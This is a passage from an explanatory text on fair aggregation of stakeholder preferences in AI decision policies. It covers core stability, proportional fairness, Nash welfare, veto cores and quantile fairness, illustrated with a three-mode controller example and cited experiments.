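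Past treatment is easier to include. If the controller ran only A last year, an operator who considers only this year's utilities will still choose half A and half B. Over the two years together, Gini welfare is highest if the controller runs only B this year, which gives each group half of the two-year total. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains policies with the reward each objective has received so far as an input, and shows that they can be fairer than policies that use only the current state. The operator still has to decide how far back to count.

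The sorted list also doesn't show who is at the bottom. If 100,000 people get nothing, the score is the same whether they are scattered across the country or make up one entire town. The town's residents may have a stronger complaint, because they share an interest that the policy ignores completely.

One response is to compare group averages, as Michailidis and colleagues do with house prices. But the result depends on how the operator draws the groups. If the controller's three blocs count as three equal stakeholders, equal thirds is the only Lorenz-optimal split, and a bloc of 100,000 people gets as much time as a bloc of 600,000. The core avoids this by giving every possible group a claim in proportion to its size.

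## Protecting groups: core stability and proportional fairness

The 300,000 people who value mode B make up 30% of the controller's stakeholders. If they could run the controller 30% of the time and it were off otherwise, they would choose B and each get a utility of 0.3. An operator who gives them less has to explain why they count for less than their share of the population.

The core extends this claim to every possible group. If |*S*| is the number of people in group *S*, the group blocks a policy π when there is another policy π′ such that

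(|*S*|/*n*) · *J*ᵢ(π′) ≥ *J*ᵢ(π) for every stakeholder *i* in *S*,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. The core is the set of policies that no group blocks. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, use this definition for AI models that many parties share. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) compares the idea to fair taxation, where no group would be better off leaving the community with its share of the resources.

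If *S* contains everyone, |*S*|/*n* is 1 and blocking is the same as Pareto dominance, so every policy in the core is Pareto-optimal. If *S* is a single person, the condition guarantees that person at least 1/*n* of the highest utility that any policy could give them. The core adds a condition for every group between these sizes.

| Split (A, B, C) | A group that blocks it | Each member's utility now | Utility from the group's share |
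|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | The 300,000 who value B | 0 | 0.3 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | The 600,000 who value A | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | The 100,000 who value C | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | None | – | – |

No other split is in the core, although every split in the table passes the Pareto test. The people who value A would block any split with *a* below 0.6, and the other two groups would block any split with *b* below 0.3 or *c* below 0.1. These minimums add up to 1, so only (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) meets them all.

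Unlike the Pareto test, the core does not weaken as *n* grows, because a blocking group needs only the consent of its own members. If every stakeholder had a twin with the same preferences, the core would stay the same, since it depends on each group's share of the population. In the controller with *n* modes, each valued by a different stakeholder, the core contains only the equal split for any *n*.

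The core can contain more than one policy. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, give an example with two groups of about equal size and three projects. Each group would get a utility of 0.6 if the whole budget went to its own project and 0.4 if it went to a shared third project. If each group spends half the budget on its own project, everyone gets 0.3. Everyone would get 0.4 from spending the whole budget on the shared project, so the whole population blocks the even split. With exactly equal groups, the core contains the plan that funds only the shared project and plans that move up to a quarter of the budget to one group's own project. If more than a quarter moved, the other group would get less than the 0.3 it could get by spending its half of the budget on its own project.

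### Proportional fairness and the Nash policy

A million people can form about 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ groups, so an operator can't check them one by one. But a single condition, proportional fairness, is enough to show that none of them blocks a policy. The mathematician Frank Kelly introduced it for sharing capacity in communication networks. A policy π is proportionally fair if no other policy gives stakeholders an average percentage change in utility above zero. In other words, every policy π′ must satisfy

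*J*₁(π′)/*J*₁(π) + *J*₂(π′)/*J*₂(π) + … + *J*ₙ(π′)/*J*ₙ(π) ≤ *n*.

If the controller moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to equal thirds, the people who value A lose 44% of their utility, those who value B gain 11%, and those who value C gain 233%. The average change, weighted by group size, is exactly zero, as it is for every other split that leaves the controller no idle time.

The policy with the highest Nash welfare is proportionally fair if utilities are non-negative, the operator can randomize, and some policy gives everyone positive utility. The proof is short. Chaudhury and colleagues use essentially the same argument, as does *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026).

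1. Let π be the policy with the highest product of utilities. It also has the highest sum of their logarithms. Take any other policy π′, and suppose the operator uses π′ with a small probability ε and π otherwise. Stakeholder *i*'s utility becomes *J*ᵢ(π) + ε[*J*ᵢ(π′) − *J*ᵢ(π)].
2. As ε rises from zero, the sum of logarithms initially changes at the rate Σᵢ [*J*ᵢ(π′) − *J*ᵢ(π)]/*J*ᵢ(π), which equals Σᵢ *J*ᵢ(π′)/*J*ᵢ(π) − *n*.
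3. If this rate were positive, a small ε would produce a policy with higher Nash welfare than π, which is impossible. The sum of the ratios is therefore at most *n*, so π is proportionally fair.
4. Now suppose that a group *S* blocked π by proposing π′. The ratio *J*ᵢ(π′)/*J*ᵢ(π) would be at least *n*/|*S*| for every member and larger for at least one, so the members' ratios would add up to more than |*S*| · *n*/|*S*| = *n*. The ratios of people outside the group are at least zero, so the total would exceed *n*, which contradicts step 3.

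The policy with the highest Nash welfare is therefore in the core. Anyone can check whether a policy is proportionally fair by finding the π′ with the largest sum of ratios. This takes one linear program, because the sum is linear in the occupancy measure of π′.

A policy can fail this audit and still be in the core. In the example with three projects, this is true of the plans that give some money to one group's own project. For such policies, the operator has to search for a blocking group. But the operator can treat people with the same reward function as one bloc, because adding someone who shares a member's reward function only increases the group's share. Three blocs form seven possible groups, and 20 blocs form about a million.

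### What breaks without the assumptions

Step 4 fails if people outside the group can have negative utilities. Suppose one policy gives each of two people a utility of 1, and another gives the first person 4 and the second −10. Among all mixtures of the two that leave nobody below zero, the first policy has the highest Nash welfare. But the first person blocks it, because half of 4 is more than 1. The operator can prevent this by excluding every policy that leaves somebody below zero. The most the first person can then get is about 1.27, and half of that is less than 1.

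The definition also requires a meaningful zero, because it assumes that a group gets nothing during the time it doesn't control. As with the Nash product, rescaling one person's utilities doesn't affect the result, but adding a constant can. If we added 1 to every stakeholder's utility under every policy, the people who value B would get 1 when the controller ran only A. Their 30% share would be worth only 0.3 · 2 = 0.6, so they would no longer block. Running only A would also maximize Nash welfare.

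Without randomization or time-sharing, the core can be empty. If the operator had to choose one mode permanently, the people who value B would block A, and those who value A would block both B and C. Maximizing Nash welfare would not help either, because every choice leaves somebody with nothing, so the product of utilities is always zero.

### Giving groups a share of the budget

Fain and colleagues define a group's claim slightly differently. A group with a share |*S*|/*n* of the population may spend that share of the budget, and it blocks if it can make every member strictly better off. Apart from ties, this agrees with the first definition when utility is proportional to spending. It also agrees for the controller, where the budget is time.

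The two definitions can give different results when people have diminishing returns. Suppose those who value C get a utility of √*c*, because the first hours matter most to them, while the other two groups still get *a* and *b*. The split with the highest Nash welfare is then about 63% A, 32% B and 5% C. With 10% of the time, the people who value C could raise their utility from 0.23 to 0.32, so they block this split under the budget definition. They don't block it under the first definition, because a tenth of their maximum utility is only 0.1. An operator who promises each group its share of the resources therefore can't rely on the Nash policy when returns diminish.

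The Lindahl equilibrium, from economics, is another way to reach the budget version of the core. Each stakeholder gets an equal imaginary budget and faces personal prices, set so that everyone chooses the same policy. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) explains that this policy is in the core, at least when the core is defined so that a blocking group must make all its members strictly better off.

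In the original controller, each person has an imaginary budget of one millionth of the total time and faces imaginary prices. Someone who values A faces a price of 1/600,000 for running A all the time, so their budget buys A for 60% of the time. The prices for people who value B and C are 1/300,000 and 1/100,000, so their budgets buy 30% and 10%. The prices for the 600,000 people who value A add up to exactly 1, so their contributions cover its cost.

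Fain and colleagues proved that this equilibrium is the Nash policy when utilities are linear. They also gave the first efficient method for a broad class of utilities that have diminishing returns but grow at least about as fast as a logarithm.

### Seven city budgets

Fain and colleagues tested the core on seven elections in which residents voted on how to spend public money. Each election had between 200 and 3,000 voters and at most 30 projects, and voters could typically choose four or five of them. A voter's utility was the number of their chosen projects that received funding, with partly funded projects counting as fractions.

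These utilities stop growing once a project has its full budget, so the efficient method didn't apply. Fain and colleagues instead adjusted one project at a time until the equilibrium conditions held almost exactly. The procedure sometimes cycled, but it converged in all seven elections after they added a little random noise to the votes.

Fain and colleagues compared the core with the allocation that maximizes total utility, which funds projects in order of votes per dollar. In Boston, more than 2,000 people voted on ten projects with a budget of $1 million. Both methods fully funded the four projects with the most votes per dollar, but the core spread the rest of the money more widely. It covered 20% of a $475,000 gym renovation that had the third-most votes, while the other method covered none of it. After Fain and colleagues converted the results into lists of whole projects, the two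 lists were identical, as they were in almost all the elections.

This is good news for cities that simply count votes, but it doesn't show that maximizing total utility protects minorities. Fain and colleagues suggest that voters' preferences may have been roughly independent, and note that the two methods can differ greatly when a large minority wants different projects from the majority. The controller case also has a large minority whose preferences differ from the majority's.

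For larger populations, the operator may not need everyone's utilities. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) gives conditions under which a budget that is approximately in the core for a random panel is also approximately in the core for the whole population.

### Clients that train a shared model

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data. The standard method, FedAvg, averages the clients' models. Chaudhury and colleagues propose CoreFed, which tries to maximize the product of the clients' utilities, where a client's utility is a constant minus the model's average error on that client's data. To do this, CoreFed gives more weight to updates from clients with low utility.

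They trained both methods on a census dataset and two image datasets, dividing the data so that each client had a different mix of categories. The clearest difference came from a larger neural network with three clients:

| Method | Client 0 | Client 1 | Client 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| CoreFed | 1.63 | 3.17 | 3.32 | 17.15 |

Client 0 blocks the FedAvg model because a third of 1.63 is about 0.54, more than twice what it had. On the census data, all three clients were better off with CoreFed. In the other four experiments, including one with ten clients, the differences were too small for any group to block the FedAvg model by proposing the CoreFed one.

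Chaudhury and colleagues also checked that switching from CoreFed to FedAvg never gave an average percentage gain. This check is weaker than showing that the CoreFed model is in the core, because it covers only one alternative. For simpler models such as linear regression, they prove that the CoreFed model is in the core. For neural networks, their proof covers only alternatives with similar parameters, and only groups that would gain by more than a chosen factor.

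They prefer the core partly because some clients have poor data. Suppose one model has errors of 1, 1 and 1,000 for three clients, and another has errors of 10, 10 and 900. The second has the lower average and the lower maximum, although it multiplies two clients' errors by ten to reduce the third's by a tenth. If each client's zero point for utility is set just below its utility under the model that is worse for it, the first two clients block the second model, and this doesn't require comparing their errors with the third client's.

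The choice of zero also matters in the experiments. If every utility in the table were 2 higher, client 0 would no longer block the FedAvg model, since a third of 3.63 is less than 2.25.

### Lotteries over statements

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the core to text. The paper represents each person with a language model prompted with their opinion, and defines the person's utility for a statement as the probability that this model would write it. The method lists possible statements, finds the lottery over them with the highest Nash welfare, and turns it into a policy that picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The lottery is in the core by the same proof as for the controller.

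They checked this on an artificial example with three choices at each of four steps, which gives 81 statements. For every group, they calculated how much all its members could gain from the group's share of the probability. No group could block the Nash lottery, however polarized the simulated people were. Groups could block a policy that always chose the statement with the highest total utility, and their possible gains grew with polarization.

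The guarantee applies only to the statements on the list. With three choices per token, a 50-token text has more than 10²³ possible versions, so Blair and Larson group tokens into blocks and consider far fewer. They prove that this can lower Nash welfare by any factor, because the shorter list may leave out the statements that everyone likes. The method also relies on stand-in models, whose scores correlated only modestly with people's own ratings on a dataset of 42 people's opinions about abortion.

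A lottery also protects people only before the draw. Blair and Larson therefore switch to the egalitarian criterion when they need a single statement, but this criterion does not guarantee core stability.

Publishing several statements avoids some of this difficulty. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) uses language models to generate a list of statements that represents a population proportionally. A common requirement for such lists is justified representation, which guarantees at least minimal representation to any group of *n*/*k* people with similar views, where *n* is the number of people and *k* the number of statements (*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, 2025). This is weaker than the core, which lets a larger group claim several places on the list. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025)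 uses justified representation to choose which online comments appear at the top.

### Decisions that cannot be divided

"30% of a policy" means nothing when the operator must make one permanent choice, and neither definition of the core helps with such a choice. Under the first definition, groups block all three of the controller's modes, so none is in the core. Under the budget definition, only the whole population has enough budget for a mode, so the core is no stricter than the Pareto test.

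Many systems make many decisions, however, and a group can claim a share of them even if each decision is indivisible. Suppose the operator divides each day into ten slots and runs one mode in each. There is one slot per 100,000 people, so the three groups can claim six, three and one. With only four slots, there is one per 250,000 people. The group that values A can claim two slots and the group that values B can claim one, but the 100,000 people who value C can't claim any.

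Voting theorists study this as the problem of electing a committee of *k* members when each of *n* voters approves some of the candidates. A voter's utility is the number of candidates they approve who win. A group of voters blocks a committee if it has at least *n*/*k* members for each candidate it proposes, and every member approves more of the proposed candidates than of the elected ones.

For years nobody knew whether every such election has a committee in the core. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that it does and found a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a committee. A computer has checked their existence proof in the proof language Lean.

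The proof gives each voter an imaginary budget of 1, part of which the voter pays to elected candidates they approve and part of which they keep in reserve. The payments must satisfy three conditions:

- No voter pays any candidate more than the voter's reserve.
- No elected candidate receives more than *n*/*k*.
- The supporters of each losing candidate have less than *n*/*k* in reserve altogether.

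In the example with ten slots, each person who values A pays 1/7 for each of the six A slots and keeps 1/7. Each A slot then receives about 85,700, and the reserves for a seventh A slot are also about 85,700. Both amounts are below the limit of 100,000. The other groups meet the conditions in the same way.

Such payments rule out every blocking group. Suppose a group proposes another committee, and each member pays the usual amount for the candidates already elected and the full reserve for each new candidate they approve. Because the reserve is at least as large as any payment, and each member gains at least one approved candidate, each member would pay at least 1. But the proposed candidates can receive at most *n*/*k* each, and the new ones receive less. The group therefore has fewer than *n*/*k* members per proposed candidate, which is too few to block.

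Before this result, researchers relied on approximate cores. One kind ignores a group's objection unless every member's utility would rise by more than a chosen factor. Another ignores it unless the group is several times larger than its proposal would normally require. Becker and colleagues report that earlier work had reduced this size factor from 16 to about 3.65 and then to 2 for approval votes. For committees elected with ranked ballots, *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) reports that the best factor had fallen from 16 to 9.82, and that no method can guarantee a factor below 2.

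Exact guarantees are harder to get when options have different costs or people value them by different amounts. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) notes that the core can then be empty. *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends the payment method to this case. If no project is worth more than 1 to anyone, some selection within the budget always ensures that no group could use its share of the money to raise every member's utility by 1 or more. This guarantee is useful when people care about many projects, but gives little protection to someone who cares about only one.

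### How little a small group can claim

The core guarantees a single person only 1/*n* of their best possible utility. If one of the controller's million stakeholders valued only a fourth mode, D, the core would give D about 32 seconds a year, while the egalitarian rule would give it a quarter of the time. In the controller with *n* modes, no policy can guarantee everyone more than 1/*n*, so guaranteeing one person more means giving someone else less.

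The same limit applies to people with harmful preferences. In the controller with safe and risky versions, the Nash policy gives the one person who profits from blackouts only about 53 seconds of risky operation a year. An operator may reasonably want to rule out even that, but would have to do so before computing the policy.

If a small group deserves more than its size alone would justify, the operator can give its members more weight. Chaudhury and colleagues define a weighted core in which a group's claim is its share of the total weight. Doubling the weight of the people who value C would increase the share of time given to their mode from 10% to about 18%. The mathematics works for any positive weights, so someone has to justify the ones the operator chooses.

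Caiata and colleagues object that a person may get a large utility and still have no voice. In their example, the first of two people gets a utility of 1 from option 1 and 0.99 from option 2, while the second gets 0 and 1. The Nash policy always chooses option 2, so the first person never gets their favourite. They propose replacing utility with the probability that the system picks a person's favourite, which here means choosing each option half the time. In 7,776 simulated problems with two to ten people, their policy averaged 97% of the highest possible total utility.

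In the same example, giving both people an equal voice through the even split raises the first person's utility from 0.99 to 0.995 but cuts the second person's from 1 to 0.5. This seems hard to justify unless being heard matters to people regardless of the result, as Caiata and colleagues argue it does.

People can also gain by lying about what they want. Fain and colleagues describe an election with two projects in which all but two people are indifferent. One values the projects at 1/3 and 2/3, and the other at 2/3 and 1/3. If both are honest, the Nash policy splits the budget equally and each gets 1/2. If the first person claims to value only the second project, it gets the whole budget and that person gets 2/3. The gain is the same however many indifferent people take part. However, the liar has to know the others' preferences quite precisely, and Fain and colleagues give a randomized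 method that makes the possible gain small in large populations.

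## Choosing when utilities cannot be compared: veto shares and quantiles

Most of the criteria so far need information that a learned reward function doesn't supply. Sums and sorted lists need a common scale, and the Nash product and the core need a meaningful zero. Suppose software infers the rewards of the controller's stakeholders from their behaviour and happens to put the 300,000 people who value B on a scale slightly more than twice as large as everyone else's. The policy with the highest sum then changes from running only A to running only B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

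### Ranking a policy by the policies it beats

Ranking policies for a stakeholder doesn't require a scale or a zero point for their utility. If a policy is better for a stakeholder than 84% of all policies, this remains true after multiplying the stakeholder's reward function by a positive number or adding a constant to it. Because there are infinitely many randomized policies, Alamdari and colleagues measure this percentage by volume rather than by counting. A policy's rank for a stakeholder is the volume of the occupancy measures that are worse for that stakeholder, divided by the volume of the whole polytope. This equals the probability that the policy is better for the stakeholder than one whose occupancy measure is drawn uniformly at random from the polytope.

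For the controller, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are running only A, only B and only C. The splits that run A for more than a share *a* of the time form a smaller copy of the triangle, with sides 1 − *a* times as long and (1 − *a*)² of the area. For someone who values A, a split that runs A for a share *a* of the time therefore beats 1 − (1 − *a*)² of all splits. The split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) beats 84% of all splits for someone who values A, 51% for someone who values B and 19% for someone who values C.

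### Vetoes in proportion to size

In 1981, Hervé Moulin proposed that any *x*% of the voters should be able to veto *x*% of the options. For example, 60% of the voters can block an option if they all prefer more than 40% of the options to it. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Ianovski and Kondratev report in *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) that Moulin proved this core is never empty, and that it is the smallest core of all such rules with this guarantee. With two voters, it consists of the Pareto-optimal options that both rank in the top half.

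Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, extended the idea to infinitely many options by replacing counts with volumes. They wanted a guarantee for groups that doesn't need the share-based core's strong assumptions about utilities. In their version, a group *S* blocks a policy if the policies that all its members prefer to it take up more than 1 − |*S*|/*n* of the total volume.

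The 600,000 people who value A all prefer the splits with more A, which take up (1 − *a*)² of the triangle. They block a split if (1 − *a*)² is more than 0.4, so *a* must be at least 1 − √0.4, or about 0.37. The other 400,000 people all prefer the splits with more of both B and C. These splits form a triangle with sides 1 − *b* − *c* = *a* times as long as the original's, so they take up *a*² of its area. The 400,000 people block a split if *a*² is more than 0.6, so *a* can be at most √0.6, or about 0.77.

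The same calculation for the other groups shows that *b* must be between 0.16 and 0.55 and *c* between 0.05 and 0.32. About 15% of all splits meet these conditions. The Nash policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) meets them, but equal thirds does not, because the 900,000 people who value A or B can just barely block it.

### Finding a policy in the veto core

Alamdari and colleagues use the following algorithm from Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues:

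1. Start with the whole polytope and put the stakeholders in some order.
2. Each stakeholder in turn cuts off the worst of the remaining policies. The slice has slightly less than 1/*n* of the polytope's original volume, and a binary search finds where to cut.
3. From the policies left at the end, choose the one with the highest total utility, after rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

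Each slice has to be a share of the original volume. If people cut off 1/*n* of what remained, later people would have less veto power than earlier ones, and about 37% of the volume would be left at the end.

The final policy survived every cut, so each stakeholder likes it at least as much as anything they cut off. Suppose every member of a group *S* prefers some set of policies to the final one. Then no member cut off any part of that set. Together the members cut off about |*S*|/*n* of the volume, so the set they prefer makes up at most about 1 − |*S*|/*n*, which is too little to block the final policy.

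The result can depend heavily on the order in which people cut. If everyone who values A cuts first, followed by those who value B and then those who value C, the controller ends up at about 37% A, 32% B and 32% C. In the opposite order, it ends up at 77% A, 17% B and 5% C. Going last is an advantage because the same area makes a thicker slice when little of the triangle is left. If people cut in random order, each group makes its proportional share of the thin and thick slices, and the result is almost exactly 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. This matches the Nash policy, although the algorithm does not use a disagreement point.

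### A policy that beats 37% of all policies for everyone

Instead of giving groups veto power, the operator can try to give every individual a high rank. A policy is *q*-quantile fair if it beats at least a share *q* of all policies for every stakeholder. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves

*q* = ((*ℓ* − 1)/*ℓ*)^(*ℓ* − 1), where *ℓ* is the number of states times the number of actions.

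This is 4/9 for *ℓ* = 3 and falls towards 1/*e*, about 37%, as *ℓ* grows. The formula doesn't include the number of stakeholders, so the guarantee is the same for three people as for three billion.

The centroid of the polytope, which is the average of all occupancy measures, achieves this. For any stakeholder, the policies that are as good as the centroid lie on a flat surface through it, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/*e* of the volume on each side. The policies worse than the centroid therefore make up at least 1/*e* of the volume for every stakeholder.

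The worst case is a cone whose tip is the stakeholder's worst policy. In a triangle, the centroid is two thirds of the way from any corner to the opposite side. A cut through the centroid parallel to that side therefore leaves a piece at the corner with (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area. In *D* dimensions, the piece at the tip has (*D*/(*D* + 1))^*D* of the volume.

This bound is the best possible when people have something to avoid. Suppose each of three people objects to a different mode of the controller. In any split of the controller's time, at least one mode runs a third of the time or more, and the person who objects to that mode prefers the split to at most 4/9 of all splits. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the bound with people who each want a different action, but this seems to be a sign error, because if each person wants a different mode, everyone prefers an equal split to 5/9 of all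 splits.

The centroid does not depend on anyone's preferences, so a much better policy may exist. The operator can search for the highest *q* that a policy can give everyone. For each value tried, the operator calculates the utility that would give each stakeholder that rank, then uses a linear program to check whether any policy gives everyone at least that much. For the controller, the best quantile rule gives equal thirds, because it depends only on the lowest rank anyone gets and not on the size of the blocs.

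A policy can also rank high for someone while giving them very little utility. In a controller with 1,000 modes, running one mode 1% of the time beats 99.996% of all policies for someone who values only that mode, because a random policy usually gives any one mode much less time. An operator who reports ranks should therefore also report the utility people get.

### Counting favourites and approvals

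Once policies have ranks, the operator can also apply ordinary voting rules. Plurality chooses the policy that is ideal for the most people. Alamdari and colleagues show that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a policy that is ideal for even about 1/√*n* times that many people.

The proof turns a hard problem about networks into a choice of policy. Each person is a node, and each link is a state with two actions, one preferred by each of the two people it connects. No policy can be ideal for two linked people, so finding the policy that is ideal for the most people means finding the largest set of people with no links between them.

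A milder rule counts a person as approving any policy they rank above at least a share α of all policies. If α is at most 1/*e*, everyone approves the centroid. If α is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. The proofs don't cover the values in between. In practice, a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per stakeholder can solve problems of moderate size.

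The Borda count adds up a policy's ranks over all stakeholders. The complexity of finding the policy with the highest count is unknown, but any *q*-quantile fair policy scores at least *q* times the maximum.

| Rule | What it looks for | Split of the controller (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most people with their ideal policy | (1, 0, 0) |
| Borda count | Highest average rank | (0.67, 0.33, 0) |
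| Best quantile | Highest rank for the worst-ranked person | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Veto core, cutting in random order | A policy that no group can block | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |

Majority rule and equality conflict even when a method doesn't need a common utility scale. The Borda count, for example, still leaves 100,000 people with nothing.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared these rules on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses is in a normal, risky or incident stage, so there are 243 states. At each step, the system can inspect one warehouse and return it to normal, or do nothing. Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and loses utility when incidents happen there. Each stakeholder's penalties have their own randomly chosen scale.

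In one setting, five stakeholders each cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten stakeholders each cared about a random subset of warehouses. The results are averages over ten random versions of each setting. Utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Nash welfare here is their geometric mean.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
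|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Best quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The best quantile rule gave the most equal results in both settings. With ten people, it had slightly lower Nash welfare, although the four rank-based rules differ in that column by not much more than the statistical error. The utilitarian rule did worst with five people because it almost ignored one of them.

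The experiment shows clearly how arbitrary scales can distort a sum or a minimum. It is weaker evidence for ranks themselves, because it doesn't test the alternative of rescaling everyone's utilities before adding them up. It also leaves out the veto core and the policy that maximizes the Nash product. The latter would have had the highest Nash welfare by definition.

### Ruling options out before choosing one

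A veto core usually contains many policies, so it may be more useful for deciding what is acceptable than for making the final choice. Dong and colleagues take this approach in their paper on collective consent. Each person reports how much they like each option and also which options they find acceptable. Society then decides which options to permit, and the answer can be all of them or none. The paper gives three reasons to block an option:

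- Too few people approve of it.
- It harms a minority disproportionately.
- A decisively better option is available.

Moulin's veto core addresses the second reason, but on its own it can give absurd results. Suppose 100 people are choosing among 101 options. Each person ranks a different one of the first 100 options last, ranks the 101st second to last, and approves of the other 99. Because each person is 1% of the population, they can block an option if they prefer more than 99% of the options to it. Each person prefers 100 of the 101 options to their least favourite, so they can block it. Together they block all of the first 100 options, even though 99 people approve of each one, and leave only the 101st, which nobody approves of.

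In the Disapproval Veto Core, a group can block an option only if the group meets Moulin's condition and every member disapproves of the option. This prevents people from vetoing something they find acceptable just because they like other options more. The rule still lets unpopular options through, including the 101st option in the example.

The approval-weighted version compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option instead of the whole population. A group *S* blocks an option with *s* approvals if |*S*|/*s* is more than the share of options that its members do not unanimously prefer to it. Options with no approvals fail automatically. If more than half the population disapproves of an option, those people can always block it because |*S*|/*s* is above 1. A small minority gains very little. For example, if everyone else approves, a group with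 10% of the population can veto 11% of the options instead of 10%.

For the controller, this means the 100,000 people who value C could insist on 5.7% of the time instead of 5.1% if they disapprove of anything less and everyone else approves. The 600,000 people who value A could rule out any split they all disapprove of.

Dong and colleagues handle the third reason by comparing the options in pairs. An option gets a vote from everyone who approves of it but not of its rival, and from everyone who disapproves of both but likes it better. An option survives if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other option. If some options have everyone's approval, only those survive. Applying this test after the approval-weighted veto core deals with all three reasons.

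The rules were tested on five datasets. CoVal contains people's judgments of AI-generated answers to many ethical prompts, with four answers per prompt. The political data come from surveys about real elections. The kidney data apply 301 people's stated priorities to 100 simulated transplant recipients at a time. In the Moral Machine data, 137 countries act as voters on 100 random policies for self-driving cars. The fifth dataset is synthetic.

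| Dataset | Cases | Disapproval Veto Core permits an option with under 50% approval | Majority approval permits an option that a minority should be able to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The approval-weighted version never made either mistake, but its definition guarantees that. How often the simpler rules fail is more informative. In 175 of the CoVal cases, at least one answer had everybody's approval, and in 132 of those the approval-weighted version also permitted answers that somebody disapproved of. Adding the pairwise test prevented this.

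These figures partly depend on how the researchers built the data. In the kidney cases, for instance, a person "approves" of a recipient whenever a formula gives a positive score. The figures also depend on the number of options. CoVal had only four answers to choose from, so a group with a quarter of the people or fewer could not veto even its least favourite.

### What happens with a million stakeholders

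The slicing algorithm needs several volume estimates for each stakeholder. With a million stakeholders, each slice is about one-millionth of the polytope, so an operator who estimates volumes by drawing random policies needs about 100 million draws to measure a slice to within 10%. The warehouse experiment used 500,000 random policies, which took up to two hours for ten stakeholders with 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of stakeholders, states or actions will require better algorithms.

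Merging people with the same reward function reduces the work. The controller then has only three blocs, and each can make its members' cuts together. To keep the last bloc from having an advantage, the operator can split the cuts into many small rounds.

If the stakeholders are too different to merge, sampling can replace the volume estimates. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) draw a list of random options, then repeatedly pick a random stakeholder and delete that person's least favourite remaining option. The last option left is very likely to be in an approximate veto core, where a group can block only if the options it prefers exceed the usual share by more than ε. The list needs on the order of 1/ε² options, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of *n*. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst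 case.

For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,800 options and almost as many deletions. But no group smaller than ε can block anything, so this would not protect the 100,000 people who value C. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1.5 million options. A computer with everyone's reward functions could handle that many, but people could not answer the questions themselves. Up to 1% of all policies may also be better for everyone than the surviving one. The operator can then use a linear program to look for a change that nobody opposes. The changed policy stays in the core because it is at least as good for everyone.

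Much smaller samples worked in their experiments, which used a language model to simulate 100 people ranking 100 political statements. The methods used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. A veto method picked statements that needed an average ε of at most 0.0014 on each of six topics. On abortion, plurality's picks needed 0.087, worse than choosing at random.

A harder problem is that volume depends on how engineers describe the system, so listing its actions differently can change the result even if no one's preferences change. Suppose they list mode C as two actions, C1 and C2, which are identical for every stakeholder. The triangle becomes a pyramid with four corners, and policies that use C heavily fill a much larger share of its volume. The smallest share of time that the veto core allows for C rises from 5% to about 20%. Under the best quantile rule, C's share rises from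 a third to about 53%, although only a tenth of the stakeholders want it.

Chooi and colleagues accept that someone has to choose how much each option counts, and recommend a distribution that the stakeholders find broadly acceptable. In their experiments, they drew a person at random and generated a statement from that person's point of view, so positions held by more people got more weight. An operator could similarly draw stakeholders at random and ask each to propose a policy. Listing C twice would then make no difference, as long as the people who value C still made the same proposals.

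## Computing one policy directly

An operator who has chosen a welfare function can usually find the best policy without computing the Pareto frontier. If the function is concave and the system can randomize, the operator can find that policy by solving a single optimization problem. The computation in each pass then grows linearly with the number of stakeholders, not exponentially.

### The welfare program

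The problem is to

maximize *W*(*J*₁(π), …, *J*ₙ(π)), where *J*ᵢ(π) = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) · *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), summed over all states and actions.

The unknowns are the frequencies *d*(*s*, *a*) in the occupancy measure, which must satisfy the polytope's linear constraints. For Nash welfare, one can use the average logarithm of utility,

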